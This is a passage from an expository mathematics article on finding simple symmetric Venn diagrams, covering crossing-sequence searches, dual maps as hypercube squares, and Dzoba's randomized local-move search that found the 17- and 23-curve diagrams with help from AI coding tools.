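Mamakani and Ruskey considered adding polar symmetry, which exchanges inside and outside. Six of the monotone seven-curve diagrams have it, but they proved that no simple symmetric monotone diagram with more than seven curves can have both symmetries. Together, the symmetries would force every region of rank (n − 1)/2 on the outer side of a crosscut to have matching inner and outer edges. Each such region would then need a crossing partway along its outer edge, because otherwise it would have only two arcs, which is impossible in a simple diagram with three or more curves.

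No two of these regions could share that crossing, so there would have to be at least as many suitable crossings as regions. One of the crossings may lie on the crosscut. With seven curves there are 3 regions and 2 other crossings, which is just enough. With 11 curves there are 23 regions and 19 other crossings, and with 13 curves there are 71 regions and 61 other crossings, which is too few in both cases.

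Mamakani and Ruskey succeeded at 13 curves by using crosscut symmetry repeatedly, an idea Ruskey explained in his 2015 talk. The seven-curve diagram that Edwards had named "Hamilton", with α equal to 3, 2, 4, 3, contains smaller structures with their own crosscut symmetry. They used the four entries of its α as a seed and searched only sequences in which this four-part pattern recurs inside α. At 11 curves this gave a new diagram, different from Newroz.

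The 304 entries of α for the 13-curve diagram begin with all 84 entries from that new 11-curve diagram. The other 220 follow the four-part pattern again:

- 8 entries that count down from 9 to 2,
- 102 entries that the pattern does not determine,
- 8 entries that count down from 10 to 3,
- the 102 undetermined entries in reverse order, with 1 added to each.

With the first 84 entries fixed, only the block of 102 has to be found. It has about 10^72 possible arrangements, much closer to the 10^59 of the successful 11-curve search than to 10^245. Mamakani and Ruskey published the 13-curve diagram together with those for 11 curves in *New roses* (2014).

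### Why the record stayed at 13

Ruskey's 2015 talk listed a simple symmetric diagram with 17 curves as an open problem. Seventeen is the next prime after 13, and a 17-curve diagram has 16 times as many regions as a 13-curve one. According to Dzoba, Mamakani and Ruskey noted that their search sequences grow about tenfold from 13 curves to 17. With crosscut symmetry, the number of entries to find rises from 304 to 3,840.

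The number of candidate sequences grows exponentially with length, so a sequence ten times as long takes far more than ten times as much work to find. Backtracking also becomes less effective if an early mistake does not cause a repeated label until hundreds or thousands of entries later. The program may then try a huge number of continuations before it returns to the mistake.

The method is also limited to monotone diagrams, and more computing power would not change this. A crossing sequence gives each curve a single place in a list, so it can only describe curves that each ray meets exactly once. In a non-monotone diagram, some ray always meets one of the curves at least three times, however the diagram is redrawn.

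Smaller cases suggest that such a search leaves out most diagrams. Most of the 56 known simple symmetric diagrams with seven curves are non-monotone, and a search with crosscut symmetry can find only 2 of the 56. Of the 3,430,404 simple diagrams with six curves, none of which can be rotationally symmetric, less than 4% are monotone by either published count. Mamakani and colleagues give 39,020 monotone diagrams, while Brenner and colleagues give 132,255.

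None of this rules out a monotone diagram with 17 curves. But Dzoba's diagrams are all non-monotone, so no search over crossing sequences could have found them. Dzoba credits Mamakani with pointing out that the earlier searches had excluded such diagrams.

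## Turning a diagram into data that a program can search

Crossing sequences can describe only monotone diagrams, so Dzoba's search works on dual maps, which every Venn diagram has. Griggs, Killian and Savage had already drawn their 2004 diagrams from dual maps, and *A New Rose* cites them as one reason mathematicians are interested in Venn diagrams.

A dual map consists only of the labels, the pairs of regions that share an arc, and the groups of regions that meet at a crossing. This is enough to reconstruct the diagram, even though the map contains no positions or shapes.

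### The three-circle diagram as a cube

The dual map of the three-circle diagram has eight points, one for each region, and 12 edges, one for each arc. Four edges enclose each of the six crossings, so the map has six four-sided faces.

The result is a cube, and the labels are the coordinates of its corners. The region 110 becomes the corner (1, 1, 0). Two regions of the three-circle diagram share an arc when their labels differ in exactly one digit, which is also when the corresponding corners of the cube share an edge. ThatsMaths' *Venn Again's Awake* (2016) draws the cube flat as two squares with their corresponding corners joined. The circles themselves correspond to an octahedron, which has 6 corners for the crossings, 12 edges for the arcs and 8 faces for the regions.

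Each face of the cube contains the four labels around one crossing:

| Circles that cross | Position of the crossing | Labels around it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | outside C | 000, 100, 110, 010 |
| A and B | inside C | 001, 101, 111, 011 |
| A and C | outside B | 000, 100, 101, 001 |
| A and C | inside B | 010, 110, 111, 011 |
| B and C | outside A | 000, 010, 011, 001 |
| B and C | inside A | 100, 110, 111, 101 |

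A short walk around the crossing of A and B outside C starts outside both circles, enters A, enters B, leaves A and then leaves B. The first two digits of the label go through all four combinations, while the third stays 0 because the whole walk is outside C. With any number of curves, the four labels around a crossing differ only in the digits of the two curves that cross there.

Circle A corresponds to the four parallel edges along which the first digit changes. Each face that contains one of these edges has another of them on its opposite side. A path from each edge to the next crosses four faces and forms a closed belt around the cube. The four regions inside A lie on one side of the belt, and the four outside A lie on the other.

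Rotating the diagram also corresponds to rotating the cube. If the cube stands on the corner 000 with 111 directly above it, a third of a turn about the vertical axis shifts every label cyclically by one place.

### More than three curves

With n curves, the labels are the corners of an n-dimensional cube. This is simply the set of all 2^n labels, with an edge between any two that differ in one digit. Fixing all but two of the digits leaves four labels that form a square, like a face of the ordinary cube. There are n(n − 1)/2 ways to choose the two digits and 2^(n−2) ways to fix the others, so the number of squares is

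n(n − 1)/2 × 2^(n−2).

For three curves the formula gives 6 squares, and the dual map uses all of them. For larger n, the dual map of a simple diagram still uses every corner, but only some of the edges and squares.

| Curves | Squares in the n-dimensional cube | Squares in the dual map | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 37.5% |
| 17 | 4,456,448 | 131,070 | 2.9% |
| 19 | 22,413,312 | 524,286 | 2.3% |
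| 23 | 530,579,456 | 8,388,606 | 1.6% |

Finding a simple Venn diagram therefore means choosing squares that fit together. In a symmetric diagram, choosing a square also means choosing the rest of its orbit, the set made up of the square and its rotated copies. For 17 curves, the task is to choose 7,710 orbits that fit together from 262,144 candidates.

### When the squares form a Venn diagram

Proposition 1 of Dzoba's paper gives conditions under which a map is the dual map of a simple n-Venn diagram:

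- Every label occurs exactly once.
- Every face is a square of the n-dimensional cube.
- The edges that belong to each curve link up into one closed cycle.
- The faces around each point form a single ring.
- The whole surface is a sphere.

If shifting every label cyclically by one place also carries the map to itself, the diagram is symmetric.

In the proof, the curves are drawn from the map as in the 2004 construction, with a crossing in the middle of each square and an arc across every edge.

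The first condition rules out missing combinations and combinations split between separate patches. A GKS diagram with all its multiple crossings pulled apart fails this condition because it has duplicate labels.

A face with six sides would put three curves through one point, so the diagram would not be simple. A four-sided face is a square of the cube only if its four labels are all different. If the labels around a face were 000, 100, 000 and 010, a walk around the point would cross A twice in a row and then B twice in a row, which means that the curves touch there without crossing. If the labels were 000, 100, 000 and 100, curve A would meet itself. The first condition already excludes both patterns from a finished diagram because they repeat a label, but a search that allows duplicate labels has to exclude them separately.

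The condition on cycles ensures that each curve is a single loop. In a symmetric 17-curve diagram, a path along any curve must pass through 15,420 squares before it returns to its start. If it returned sooner, the curve would consist of two or more separate loops. Two separate loops divide a sphere into three pieces, so either the inside or the outside of the curve would be in two parts. In *Counterexamples to two conjectures on Venn diagrams*, Brenner, Kleist and colleagues (2025) state the condition as a requirement that the regions inside each curve be connected to one another, and that the regions outside it be connected too.

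The ring of faces around a point corresponds to the crossings on the boundary of one region. A program that reads a list of squares identifies regions only by their labels, so it would treat two separate patches with the same label as a single point. Counting the different labels would not reveal this mistake, but requiring a single ring would, because the squares around that point would form two rings. If a neighbour of one patch also had the same label as a neighbour of the other, an edge would belong to four squares instead of two.

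Squares can also fit together into the wrong surface, such as that of a ring doughnut. The four-dimensional cube contains an example with all 16 labels as its points, 32 edges and 16 squares. Every edge belongs to two squares, and four squares form a single ring around each point. But points minus edges plus squares is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, whereas for a sphere it is 2. Each curve in this example also splits into two loops. Curves on a doughnut cannot in general be moved to a flat page without extra crossings. Curves on a sphere can, because one can puncture the sphere inside the region 00…0 and flatten it, which makes that region the outside of the drawing.

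Without the symmetry condition, the map would still give a simple Venn diagram, but not a symmetric one. To test for symmetry, a program shifts the four labels of each square by one place and checks that the resulting square is also in the list. The proposition also requires the shift to turn the sphere without reflecting it. This follows when n is odd, because n shifts return every label to its starting place, but an odd number of reflections would leave the map reflected.

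None of these conditions requires the diagram to be monotone. To test for that, one can draw an arrow on every edge from the label with fewer ones to the label with more. According to the *Venn Diagram Survey*, the diagram is monotone exactly when 00…0 is the only point with no incoming arrow and 11…1 is the only point with no outgoing arrow.

### Certificates

A certificate lists the four labels of every square in a dual map. The six rows of labels in the table for the three circles are a certificate for that diagram. Dzoba's certificates have the same form, with one entry for each crossing, from 131,070 entries for 17 curves to 8,388,606 for 23.

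A 23-curve certificate takes up 889 MB in JSON, a plain-text data format. That is about 106 characters per face, enough for four 23-digit labels and some punctuation. Compression reduces the file to about 103 MB.

The list is longer than necessary, since one square from each orbit determines the others in that orbit. For 23 curves, 364,722 squares would be enough. With the full list, a program can test the symmetry instead of assuming it.

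The programs that check certificates work out the curves and the neighbours of each square by matching squares that share an edge, since a certificate lists neither. A certificate also does not fix the shape of the curves, so many different drawings can come from the same certificate.

Dzoba relaxes only the first condition during the search. The program's moves exchange small groups of squares, with all their rotated copies, and preserve the other conditions. Because labels may be missing or repeated during the search, the program has to track points individually. The search ends when every label occurs exactly once, and the program can then write out the certificate.

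### Winkler's conjecture and the list of six-curve diagrams

Dual maps also led to the recent counterexamples to Winkler's conjecture that one can always add a curve to a simple Venn diagram and keep it simple.

A new curve has to pass through every region exactly once, cutting each in two. In the dual map, this means following the edges along a closed route that visits every point exactly once, which mathematicians call a Hamilton cycle. On the cube, one such route is

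000, 100, 110, 010, 011, 111, 101, 001, and back to 000.

A fourth curve drawn along this route through the three circles adds eight crossings to the existing six, giving the 14 that a simple 4-Venn diagram requires. Winkler showed that a simple diagram with at least two curves can be extended to a larger simple one exactly when its dual map has a Hamilton cycle.

A Venn diagram is easy to extend if it has a removable curve, meaning one whose removal leaves a smaller Venn diagram. Such a curve touches every region, so a new curve can run alongside it, changing sides once on each arc. A counterexample therefore had to be a diagram with no removable curve.

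Brenner and colleagues found a six-curve diagram with no Hamilton cycle. It contains 12 regions, whose ranks are all even or all odd, that have only 11 neighbours in total, and a Hamilton cycle would have to enter a different neighbour after each of the 12. They extended the example to every larger number of curves by joining two copies of a diagram, one of them mirrored, and drawing the new curve around one copy. The 12 regions and their 11 neighbours remain intact in the other copy.

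They had already found a seven-curve counterexample by other methods. To find the smallest counterexamples, they listed every simple diagram with six curves. Their program cut each dual map along one curve into two halves with the same boundary in the five-dimensional cube. A six-curve map has 124 edges, so at least one curve must account for 22 or more of them. The program therefore needed to try only boundaries with 22 to 32 edges. There are about 13 million of these, counting those related by a symmetry of the cube as one. The program found every way to fill each boundary with squares, then tested which pairs of fillings make a Venn diagram.

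This took about 30 hours on a desktop computer, and removing duplicates and analysing the results took about 60 more. The final list has 3,430,404 diagrams. Two diagrams count as the same if they differ only by a reflection or by which region is on the outside. Counting each choice of outside region separately gives 219,170,802 diagrams.

Of the 72 diagrams that cannot be extended, 17 fail because of a shortage of neighbours like the one above. In the other 55, every region can be paired with a neighbour, but there is still no Hamilton cycle.

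None of the 72 is monotone, so Winkler's conjecture could still be true for monotone diagrams, although Brenner and colleagues expect that it is not. The list contains 32,255 monotone diagrams, less than 1% of the total, and a second method gave the same number. Brenner and colleagues' later paper on minimum diagrams gives 132,255, which appears to be a misprint. The counts for five and six curves are 11 and 32,255, and moving a comma turns "11, 32255" into "1, 132255". The new list still conflicts with the earlier count of 39,020 by Mamakani and colleagues. That count treats diagrams with different outside regions as distinct, and counting the same way now gives 77,395.

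The listing program runs in reasonable time only up to six curves, where a dual map has 62 squares. At 17 curves a dual map has 131,070 squares, which made listing every diagram infeasible, and Dzoba searched for just one at a time.

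## The 17-curve diagrams and the search that found them

Dzoba's search starts from a symmetric drawing with too many regions and alters it in small steps until every label occurs exactly once. For 17 curves, the starting point is the resolved 2004 diagram, which has 69,394 duplicate regions in 4,082 orbits. At each step, a program proposes a local change to the curves, calculates how it would affect the missing and duplicated labels, and accepts or rejects it by a partly random rule. This search produced all four 17-curve diagrams. Claude designed and wrote the search, and Codex identified the need for two of the five kinds of local change.

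### The five moves

The Hamming distance between two labels is the number of digits in which they differ. For example, 1100 and 1010 differ in the second and third digits, so their Hamming distance is 2. Each kind of move involves labels at a fixed Hamming distance from one another.

A lens insertion starts where a path along curve A leaves curve B and then enters curve C, with no other crossing in between. Labelled with only the digits for A, B and C, in that order, the regions along the path are 010, 000 and 001 outside A, and 110, 100 and 101 inside it. The move pushes B and C past each other until they overlap in a lens, so that the path enters C before it leaves B. A cuts the lens into two new regions, 011 and 111. The regions 000 and 100 still exist but no longer border each other along this stretch of A. The move turns two crossings into four and adds two regions whose labels differ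 in one digit.

A lens removal is the reverse. It needs two neighbouring regions with three arcs each, and it deletes both.

A triangle flip needs only one region bounded by three arcs. It slides one of the three curves across the point where the other two cross, so the region shrinks to nothing and a new triangle opens on the other side of that point. The new triangle's label differs from the old one in the digits for all three curves, a Hamming distance of 3. For example, if the old region was outside all three curves (000), the new one is inside all three (111). The numbers of crossings and regions stay the same.

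A bigon is a region bounded by only two arcs. To insert one, the program takes two curves that border the same region and pushes part of one across the other, which adds two crossings. The bigon is on the opposite side of both curves from the old region (inside both if the region was outside both), so its label is at Hamming distance 2 from the old region's label. The push also cuts the old region into two pieces that both keep its label. Removing a bigon pulls the curves apart again, which deletes the bigon and joins the regions at its two ends.

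| Move | Crossings involved, before and after | Change in regions | Effect on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens insertion | 2 → 4 | +2 | adds two labels at Hamming distance 1 |
| Lens removal | 4 → 2 | −2 | deletes one region for each of two labels at distance 1 |
| Triangle flip | 3 → 3 | 0 | replaces one label with another at distance 3 |
| Bigon insertion | 0 → 2 | +2 | duplicates one label and adds another at distance 2 |
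| Bigon removal | 2 → 0 | −2 | deletes one region for each of two labels at distance 2 |

A finished diagram with three or more curves cannot contain a bigon, a region with two sides, because the separate regions at its two corners would have the same label. But bigons can appear during the search, because a lens insertion or triangle flip removes a side from some of the surrounding regions and can turn a three-sided region into a bigon. Lens removals and triangle flips act only on three-sided regions, so deleting a bigon requires a separate move, the bigon removal.

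Mathematicians have long used moves like these. In *Untangling Planar Curves*, Chang and Erickson (2017) describe three that are enough to break any gradual deformation of closed curves into a finite number of steps: removing an empty loop, separating two strands that bound an empty bigon, and flipping an empty triangle. These are flat versions of the Reidemeister moves, which knot theorists use to change one drawing of a knot into another. Dzoba's search does not need the loop move because none of the curves crosses itself.

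The lens insertion is a shortcut for a bigon insertion followed by a triangle flip. In the example above, one could first push B and C together on the outer side of A, which would create a bigon labelled 011 and cut off a small triangle labelled 000, a duplicate. Flipping that triangle across A would turn it into 111. The lens insertion has the same result without the temporary duplicate.

On the dual map, the lens moves and triangle flips replace some faces of a cube with the rest, as *Flipping Cubical Meshes* (Bern, Eppstein and Erickson) explains for meshes of four-sided cells. A lens insertion replaces two neighbouring faces with the other four, adding the two corners that the original pair did not touch. A triangle flip replaces the three faces around one corner with the three around the opposite corner.

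Bern and colleagues also list two exchanges that would not help this search. One replaces a single face with the other five, which would add an 18th curve by drawing a closed loop around a crossing. The other replaces a strip of three faces with the remaining three, which cuts a curve in two places and rejoins the ends differently. This can split the curve into separate loops. Dzoba's five moves only shift the curves, so there are always 17 and each stays in one piece.

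### Making each move in 17 places

A single lens insertion would break the symmetry, so the program makes the same move in all 17 rotated positions at once. Together, the 17 insertions add 34 regions, which form two orbits. The copies of the move must not overlap, because one could destroy a crossing that another needs.

Radtke, Felsner and colleagues (2023), in *Flip Graph Connectivity for Arrangements of Pseudolines and Pseudocircles*, mention a similar requirement for curves that behave like great circles on a sphere. Each triangle flip must happen together with a flip of the opposite triangle, or the curves temporarily stop behaving like great circles.

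In principle, bigon moves and triangle flips can turn any symmetric drawing of 17 curves into any other. One curve can change shape gradually, always keeping the centre inside it, while the other 16 follow as rotated copies. Each change in the pattern of crossings is then one of these moves, made in 17 places. The moves could therefore lead from the starting drawing to any of the finished diagrams, if any exist.

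The number of moves need not be enormous either. Chang and Erickson proved that for k closed curves with at most N crossings, the worst-case number of moves needed to get from one drawing to another grows in proportion to N^(3/2) + Nk + k². Their theorem does not require the drawings in between to be symmetric, so it gives only a rough idea of how many moves are needed here. The hard part is choosing the right moves, because almost every sequence leads to a drawing with many missing or duplicated labels.

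### Measuring how far a drawing is from finished

The program gives each drawing an energy:

E = (number of missing labels) + λ × (number of duplicate regions)

A label that occurs in three regions counts as two duplicates. The weight λ sets how much a duplicate counts compared with a missing label. When E is zero, every label occurs exactly once, and the drawing is a symmetric Venn diagram because the moves preserve the other conditions.

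The starting drawing has no missing labels, so its energy is 69,394 × λ, which is about 20,818 when λ is 0.3 and 69,394 when λ is 1.

Every lens or bigon move adds or removes two orbits of regions, and a triangle flip leaves the number unchanged. Eliminating the 4,082 surplus orbits therefore takes 2,041 more removals than insertions.

It also follows that the number of duplicate orbits minus the number of missing orbits is always even. A drawing can never be just one orbit away from finished. When λ is 1, the lowest energy above zero is 34, which corresponds to two defective orbits of 17. One further move can finish such a drawing if the defects are in the right places:

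- If two orbits are missing and their labels are at Hamming distance 1, a lens insertion can add both.
- If one orbit is missing and another is duplicated, a triangle flip can turn the extra copy into the missing label, provided that the copy has three sides and the labels are at distance 3.
- If two orbits are duplicated, a lens removal can delete both extra copies when they are three-sided neighbours. A bigon removal can do it when one extra copy is a bigon and the two copies of the other label lie at its ends.

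The distances only have to hold for some rotation of the labels, because each orbit contains all 17 rotations. But the right distances are not enough. A lens insertion, for example, also needs a stretch of curve in the drawing where the two neighbouring crossings would produce exactly those labels.

### Accepting moves that make things worse

A program that accepted only improvements would soon get stuck in a drawing that no single move improves. Dzoba's program follows the Metropolis rule instead, named after the physicist Nicholas Metropolis. It accepts every move that lowers the energy or leaves it unchanged. If a move would raise the energy by an amount ΔE, the program accepts it with probability

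exp(−ΔE/T).

The temperature T controls how readily the program accepts harmful moves. At a very low temperature it rejects nearly all of them, and at a very high one it accepts nearly every move, so the drawing changes almost at random. Half of the proposed moves target defects, and the rest are random.

Suppose T is 0.25 and each orbit counts as one defect instead of 17. A change that adds one duplicate then raises the energy by λ. When λ is 0.3, the program accepts the change with probability exp(−0.3/0.25), or about 0.30. When λ is 1, the probability is exp(−1/0.25), or about 0.02. Raising λ from 0.3 to 1 makes the program about 16 times less likely to accept a new duplicate.

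This case is simplified, because real moves change the defects in pairs. The table gives the probabilities for some combinations that do occur, again at T = 0.25.

| Result of the move, in orbits | Change in energy | Probability at λ = 0.3 | Probability at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two new duplicates | 2λ | 0.09 | 0.0003 |
| One label lost, one new duplicate | 1 + λ | 0.006 | 0.0003 |
| One duplicate removed, one label lost | 1 − λ | 0.06 | 1 |
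| One missing label added, one new duplicate | λ − 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two duplicates removed | −2λ | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 0.3, the search penalizes duplicates lightly and missing labels heavily. The program often creates new duplicates while rearranging the curves, but it seldom removes the only copy of a label, even to get rid of a duplicate. The drawing therefore stays crowded and keeps nearly all its labels.

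As λ rises, the penalty for extra regions grows, and removals increasingly outnumber insertions. This resembles simulated annealing, a standard method in which a program gradually lowers the temperature so that a random search settles into a good state, but here the effect applies only to duplicates. At λ = 0.3 and T = 0.25, the program accepts new duplicates as readily as it would at λ = 1 and T = 0.83. The penalty for losing a label stays the same throughout, so the probability of accepting a move that only loses one label stays at about 0.02.

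At λ = 1, exchanging a duplicate for a missing label does not change the energy. This helps near the end of a run. Suppose two orbits are missing but their labels are too far apart for one lens insertion to add both. The program can insert one of them together with a label that already exists, which leaves one missing orbit and one duplicate, and the energy stays at 34. Further moves can shift the duplicate or exchange the defects again until they happen to be where one move can remove both.

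### Why duplicates have to be allowed

A more obvious approach would be to forbid duplicates and build the diagram by adding missing labels. According to Dzoba, this method gets stuck when 98.3% of the labels are present. At 17 curves, about 2,200 labels, or roughly 130 orbits, would still be missing.

A likely reason is that, without duplicates, a lens can be inserted only where both of the labels it would add are missing. Such places are common at first but become rare as the diagram fills up. If 1.7% of the labels were missing and scattered at random, both labels would be missing at only about one place in 3,500. The missing labels in a real drawing are not scattered at random, but the problem is the same.

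The other moves are little help. A bigon insertion always duplicates a label, so the rule would forbid it. A triangle flip can swap an existing label for a missing one at distance 3, but the number of missing labels stays the same. Removals make room for new attempts but increase the number of missing labels.

When duplicates are allowed, a lens insertion is useful even if only one of its two labels is missing. In the same random model, at least one is missing at about one place in 30. If only one is missing, the other label occurs twice after the insertion, and the program can delete either copy later. The easier copy to delete may be the original, far from the insertion. A temporary duplicate can thus lead to a rearrangement that would otherwise have required many moves at once.

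Dzoba's search starts with every label present, so most of the work is removing duplicates. Some labels go missing along the way, but the program does not have to fit in the last few thousand labels one pair at a time.

### The runs with 17 curves

The first fifteen runs each began with the resolved 2004 diagram and raised λ from 0.3 to 1 over three hours. Three reached zero energy, each with a different diagram. A further 40-minute cycle produced a fourth. In a later batch, seven of ten runs finished.

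The success rates, 20% in the earlier batch and 70% in the later one, are rough estimates because the batches are small. But they show that the search could find simple symmetric 17-curve diagrams repeatedly, rather than just once by luck.

A run that stops at a positive energy has not found a diagram in the time allowed. Another run from the same starting point may succeed with different random choices, so a failed run doesn't show whether a diagram exists.

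### The same search with 11 and 13 curves

Dzoba also ran the search at the two sizes for which simple symmetric diagrams were already known. Each run used a different seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

| Curves | Orbits of crossings in a finished diagram | Runs that finished | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 186 | 200 of 200 | median 0.8 seconds |
| 13 | 630 | 11 of 13 | median 52 seconds |
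| 17 | 7,710 | 3 of the first 15, 7 of 10 later | three-hour schedule for the first 15 |

The running time grows much faster than the number of orbits. A 13-curve diagram has 3.4 times as many orbits as an 11-curve one, but the median time was 65 times as long. The three-hour time for 17 curves cannot be compared directly with these medians, because Dzoba fixed the length of that schedule in advance.

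These results show that Dzoba's search does not need a special trick for each size. It needs only the 2004 construction, which works for every prime, and does not rely on crosscut symmetry or a smaller diagram. Mamakani and Ruskey, by contrast, had to build parts of smaller diagrams into their search to get from 11 curves to 13.

These results don't show how much faster the new method is. *A New Rose* gives no running time to compare with, and computers improved a great deal between 2012 and 2026. Mamakani and Ruskey looked only for monotone diagrams with crosscut symmetry, while Dzoba's search accepts any simple symmetric diagram. Its quick success doesn't mean that it would quickly find a diagram of the more restricted kind.

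The comparison also doesn't show which change mattered more, because Dzoba dropped the restriction to monotone diagrams and replaced backtracking with a random search that allows duplicates at the same time. Either change could account for much of the improvement. One could separate their effects by restricting the new search to monotone diagrams and seeing whether it still finishes at 11 and 13 curves.

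If a backtracking program tries every possible sequence without finding a diagram, it proves that no diagram of that kind exists. The exhaustive search for monotone seven-curve diagrams proved its list complete in the same way. Dzoba's program searches randomly, so it can find diagrams, but however long it runs, it cannot prove that there are none or that a list of them is complete.

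## The 23-curve diagrams

The search for a 23-curve diagram began on 20 September 2026, the day Dzoba obtained the first 19-curve diagram. It produced nothing for two weeks, then six diagrams within about eleven hours, the first late on 5 October and the last on the morning of 6 October. The successful runs used the same moves and energy as before, but raised λ over twelve days and then cooled the drawing for most of another day.

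### A larger drawing and a faster program

A finished 23-curve diagram has 8,388,608 regions, 16 times as many as a 19-curve one. The search starts from the resolved 2004 diagram, which has another 5.3 million duplicates. A single saved state takes 1.4 GB.

The original program stored the whole drawing, although the symmetry makes 22 of every 23 regions redundant. Codex rewrote it to store one representative of each orbit and to apply every move through the rotation. For the starting diagram, the new version stores 596,198 crossings instead of 13,712,554. The moves, the energy and the acceptance rule stayed the same. On the same amount of work at 23 curves, the new version ran 3.3 times faster and used 1.1 GB of memory.

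An error introduced in the rewrite might have explained why no run finished, so a control test on 29 September compared the old and new versions of the program at 17 curves, with eight runs each on the three-hour schedule. All eight runs of the new version finished, compared with five of the old. The difference may be luck, since all three failures would fall to the old version about one time in ten if the two were equally good. But the test gave no sign that the rewrite had made the search worse. It could not rule out an error that appears only at larger sizes, though the rewritten program did eventually finish at 23 curves.

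Codex prepared a second starting diagram. At 19 curves, a duplicate of the label {0, 3, 4} (inside curves 0, 3 and 4 only) had blocked the search because it had too many arcs for a triangle flip to move it. The standard 23-curve starting diagram has 54 duplicated labels of this kind, counting rotated copies as one. All have low or high rank, and each has at least one copy with eight or more arcs. To make the second diagram, Codex eliminated 33 of these duplicates. The total number of duplicate regions did not change, so other labels must have gained copies. Some runs started from this diagram and others from the standard one.

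### Two defects short of a diagram

When λ is 1, the energy E of a 23-curve drawing is always a multiple of 46, just as it is a multiple of 34 for 17 curves. A drawing with E = 46 has two wrong orbits out of 364,722.

For two weeks, every line of runs that reached low energy stopped at 230, 138, 92 or 46, which correspond to ten, six, four and two defective orbits.

Every stalled drawing that Dzoba and the AI systems examined had at least one duplicated label near a pole, with a rank of at most 4 or at least 19. Dzoba calls this part of the diagram the crust. Only 21,806 labels, or 0.26% of the total, have such ranks, so duplicates scattered at random would seldom land there.

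The clearest case is c5, a lineage (a run together with the later runs that continue from its saved states) that started from the adjusted diagram. λ rose over eight days, and then T fell from 0.25 to 0.14 during 24 hours of cooling. On 1 October the lineage reached E = 46, with the label {0, 7, 9} duplicated. Both copies had four arcs, one too many for a triangle flip.

Eleven continuations ran from this state on cloud computers for three days without improving it. Another twelve runs "melted" the drawing. They lowered λ, which reduces the penalty for duplicates and makes the curves easier to rearrange. They also used a kind of proposal that Claude had added during the 19-curve search, which tries to remove an arc from a duplicate region with more than three. Then they raised λ again. The runs used three different lengths of melting, but {0, 7, 9} still had two copies in all 28 saved states.

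A sister lineage, c8, followed another eight-day ramp from the standard starting diagram. It stopped at E = 92 with four duplicated labels, {0, 3, 4} and three of rank 20 or 21, all near the poles. None of its 21 continuations reached E = 46 in three days.

The label {0, 7, 9} was still single when c5 finished its ramp, so this duplicate arose during the cooling. Cooling the same state again with different random choices might avoid it. Of 24 new attempts, 13 reached E = 46, and nine of those avoided duplicating {0, 7, 9}. But all nine had a different pair of duplicates near the poles, consisting of {0, 2, 5, 6} and either {0, 8} or {0, 3, 4}. None of the attempts got below 46 in the 6 to 13 hours before the budget for that cloud computer ran out. This suggests that the cause of the problem was already present at the end of the ramp.

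### Other remedies that failed

Dzoba reports the failures in unusual detail, with the number of runs for each.

| Attempt | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud runs from the best laptop states, 26–30 September | 56 | none below 138 |
| Long runs at E = 138 on the laptop | 3 | no diagram |
| Continuations of c5 from E = 46 | 11 | no improvement in three days |
| Continuations of c8 from E = 92 | 21 | none reached 46 |
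| Melting and raising λ again | 12 | {0, 7, 9} still duplicated in every saved state |
| New coolings from the end of c5's ramp | 24 | 13 reached 46, none went lower |
| Three-hour tests of an engine with a memory | 8 | none finished |
| Ten-minute runs at T = 0.01 | 6 | all stayed at 46 |
| Continuations with T at 0.25, as at the end of the 19-curve search | 3 | none finished |
| Fresh starts under early stopping rules | 2 | stopped at about 780 and 550 |
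| Fresh starts with a four-day ramp | 112 | none below 138 by 6 October |

The 56 cloud runs tried several temperature schedules. With T fixed at 0.10 or 0.08, the drawings got stuck at energies of 500 to 600, because the program rejected nearly every harmful move before the curves had found a good arrangement. Gradual cooling lowered the energy to between 230 and 276, then made no progress for five hours. Melting at λ = 0.35 raised the energy of 16 runs to about 22,000. Twenty-one of the 56 runs stood at an energy of 138, and none went lower in 35 hours.

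The engine with a memory, a variant by Codex, combined two standard methods, tabu search and backtracking. Tabu search records recent changes and avoids undoing them, so that the program does not keep returning to the same few drawings. Backtracking returns to an earlier state when progress stops. In the first batch of tests, two runs with the memory switched off reached energies of 1,426 and 1,518, while the two paired runs with backtracking got no lower than 1,840 and 1,748. No run in the second batch got below 92.

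Codex also built programs that examined stalled drawings exhaustively instead of at random. One started from drawings at E = 46 and tried sequences of up to six triangle flips that left the numbers of missing and duplicated labels unchanged. It never found a drawing that one further move could finish. This rules out only a small set of short routes, because a route to a finished diagram may need more than six flips or have to pass through drawings with more defects.

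### Twelve days of raising λ

The two lineages that succeeded, c6 and c9, had started on 22 September, before most of these attempts. c6 began with the adjusted starting diagram and c9 with the standard one. In both lineages, three in ten of the targeted proposals that landed on a duplicate with more than three arcs were attempts to reduce its number of arcs.

Both lineages began with λ at 0.3 and T at 0.25. About twenty hours after the start, a new schedule slowed the ramp so that λ would reach 1 after twelve days. Twelve days is 96 times as long as the three-hour ramp used for 17 curves, and the 23-curve diagram has 47 times as many orbits.

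When the ramp ended on 4 October, c6 had an energy of 3,082 (134 defective orbits) and c9 had an energy of 3,036 (132 defective orbits). λ stayed at 1 and T at 0.25 for about an hour. Then a 24-hour cooling began, which was to lower T to 0.14.

Cooling makes new defects much rarer. In the simplified model used for 17 curves, which counts each orbit as one defect, the program accepts a move that creates two defects about 3 times in 10,000 at λ = 1 and T = 0.25. At T = 0.14 the probability is exp(−2/0.14), or about 6 in 10 million, more than 500 times smaller. Moves that leave the energy unchanged are as likely to be accepted as before, so the remaining defects can still move around the drawing.

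The 17-curve search had finished without any cooling, probably because its drawings are smaller. At a given temperature, the number of chance defects should grow with the number of places where they can occur. A temperature that leaves a 17-curve drawing with a handful of defective orbits could therefore leave a 23-curve drawing with more than a hundred.

Both lineages reached E = 92 on the afternoon of 5 October, 16 to 17 hours into the cooling. Each drawing was missing two labels, with ranks between 9 and 16, and duplicated two others, with ranks between 8 and 12. These were the first drawings at this energy with no duplicate near a pole.

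### Six diagrams in eleven hours

That evening, twelve continuations started from these drawings and from the drawings at E = 46 that soon followed. Nine kept λ at 1 and T at 0.14, and five of those produced diagrams. The other three used the settings that had worked at the end of the 19-curve search, with T at 0.25, and none finished.

A separate experiment produced a sixth diagram, which was the first to appear. On the same evening, a test of Codex's engine with a memory began on the laptop, starting from an earlier c6 drawing at E = 184. The engine was to run first without its memory features and then with backtracking, for up to 3 hours and 10 minutes each. The first part reached zero energy after 69 minutes of searching, so the second part never ran. According to the run's records, the memory features did nothing during the successful part, so the result doesn't show whether they help.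 Dzoba calls the result the pilot diagram. Nobody read it until three of the later diagrams had already passed their checks.

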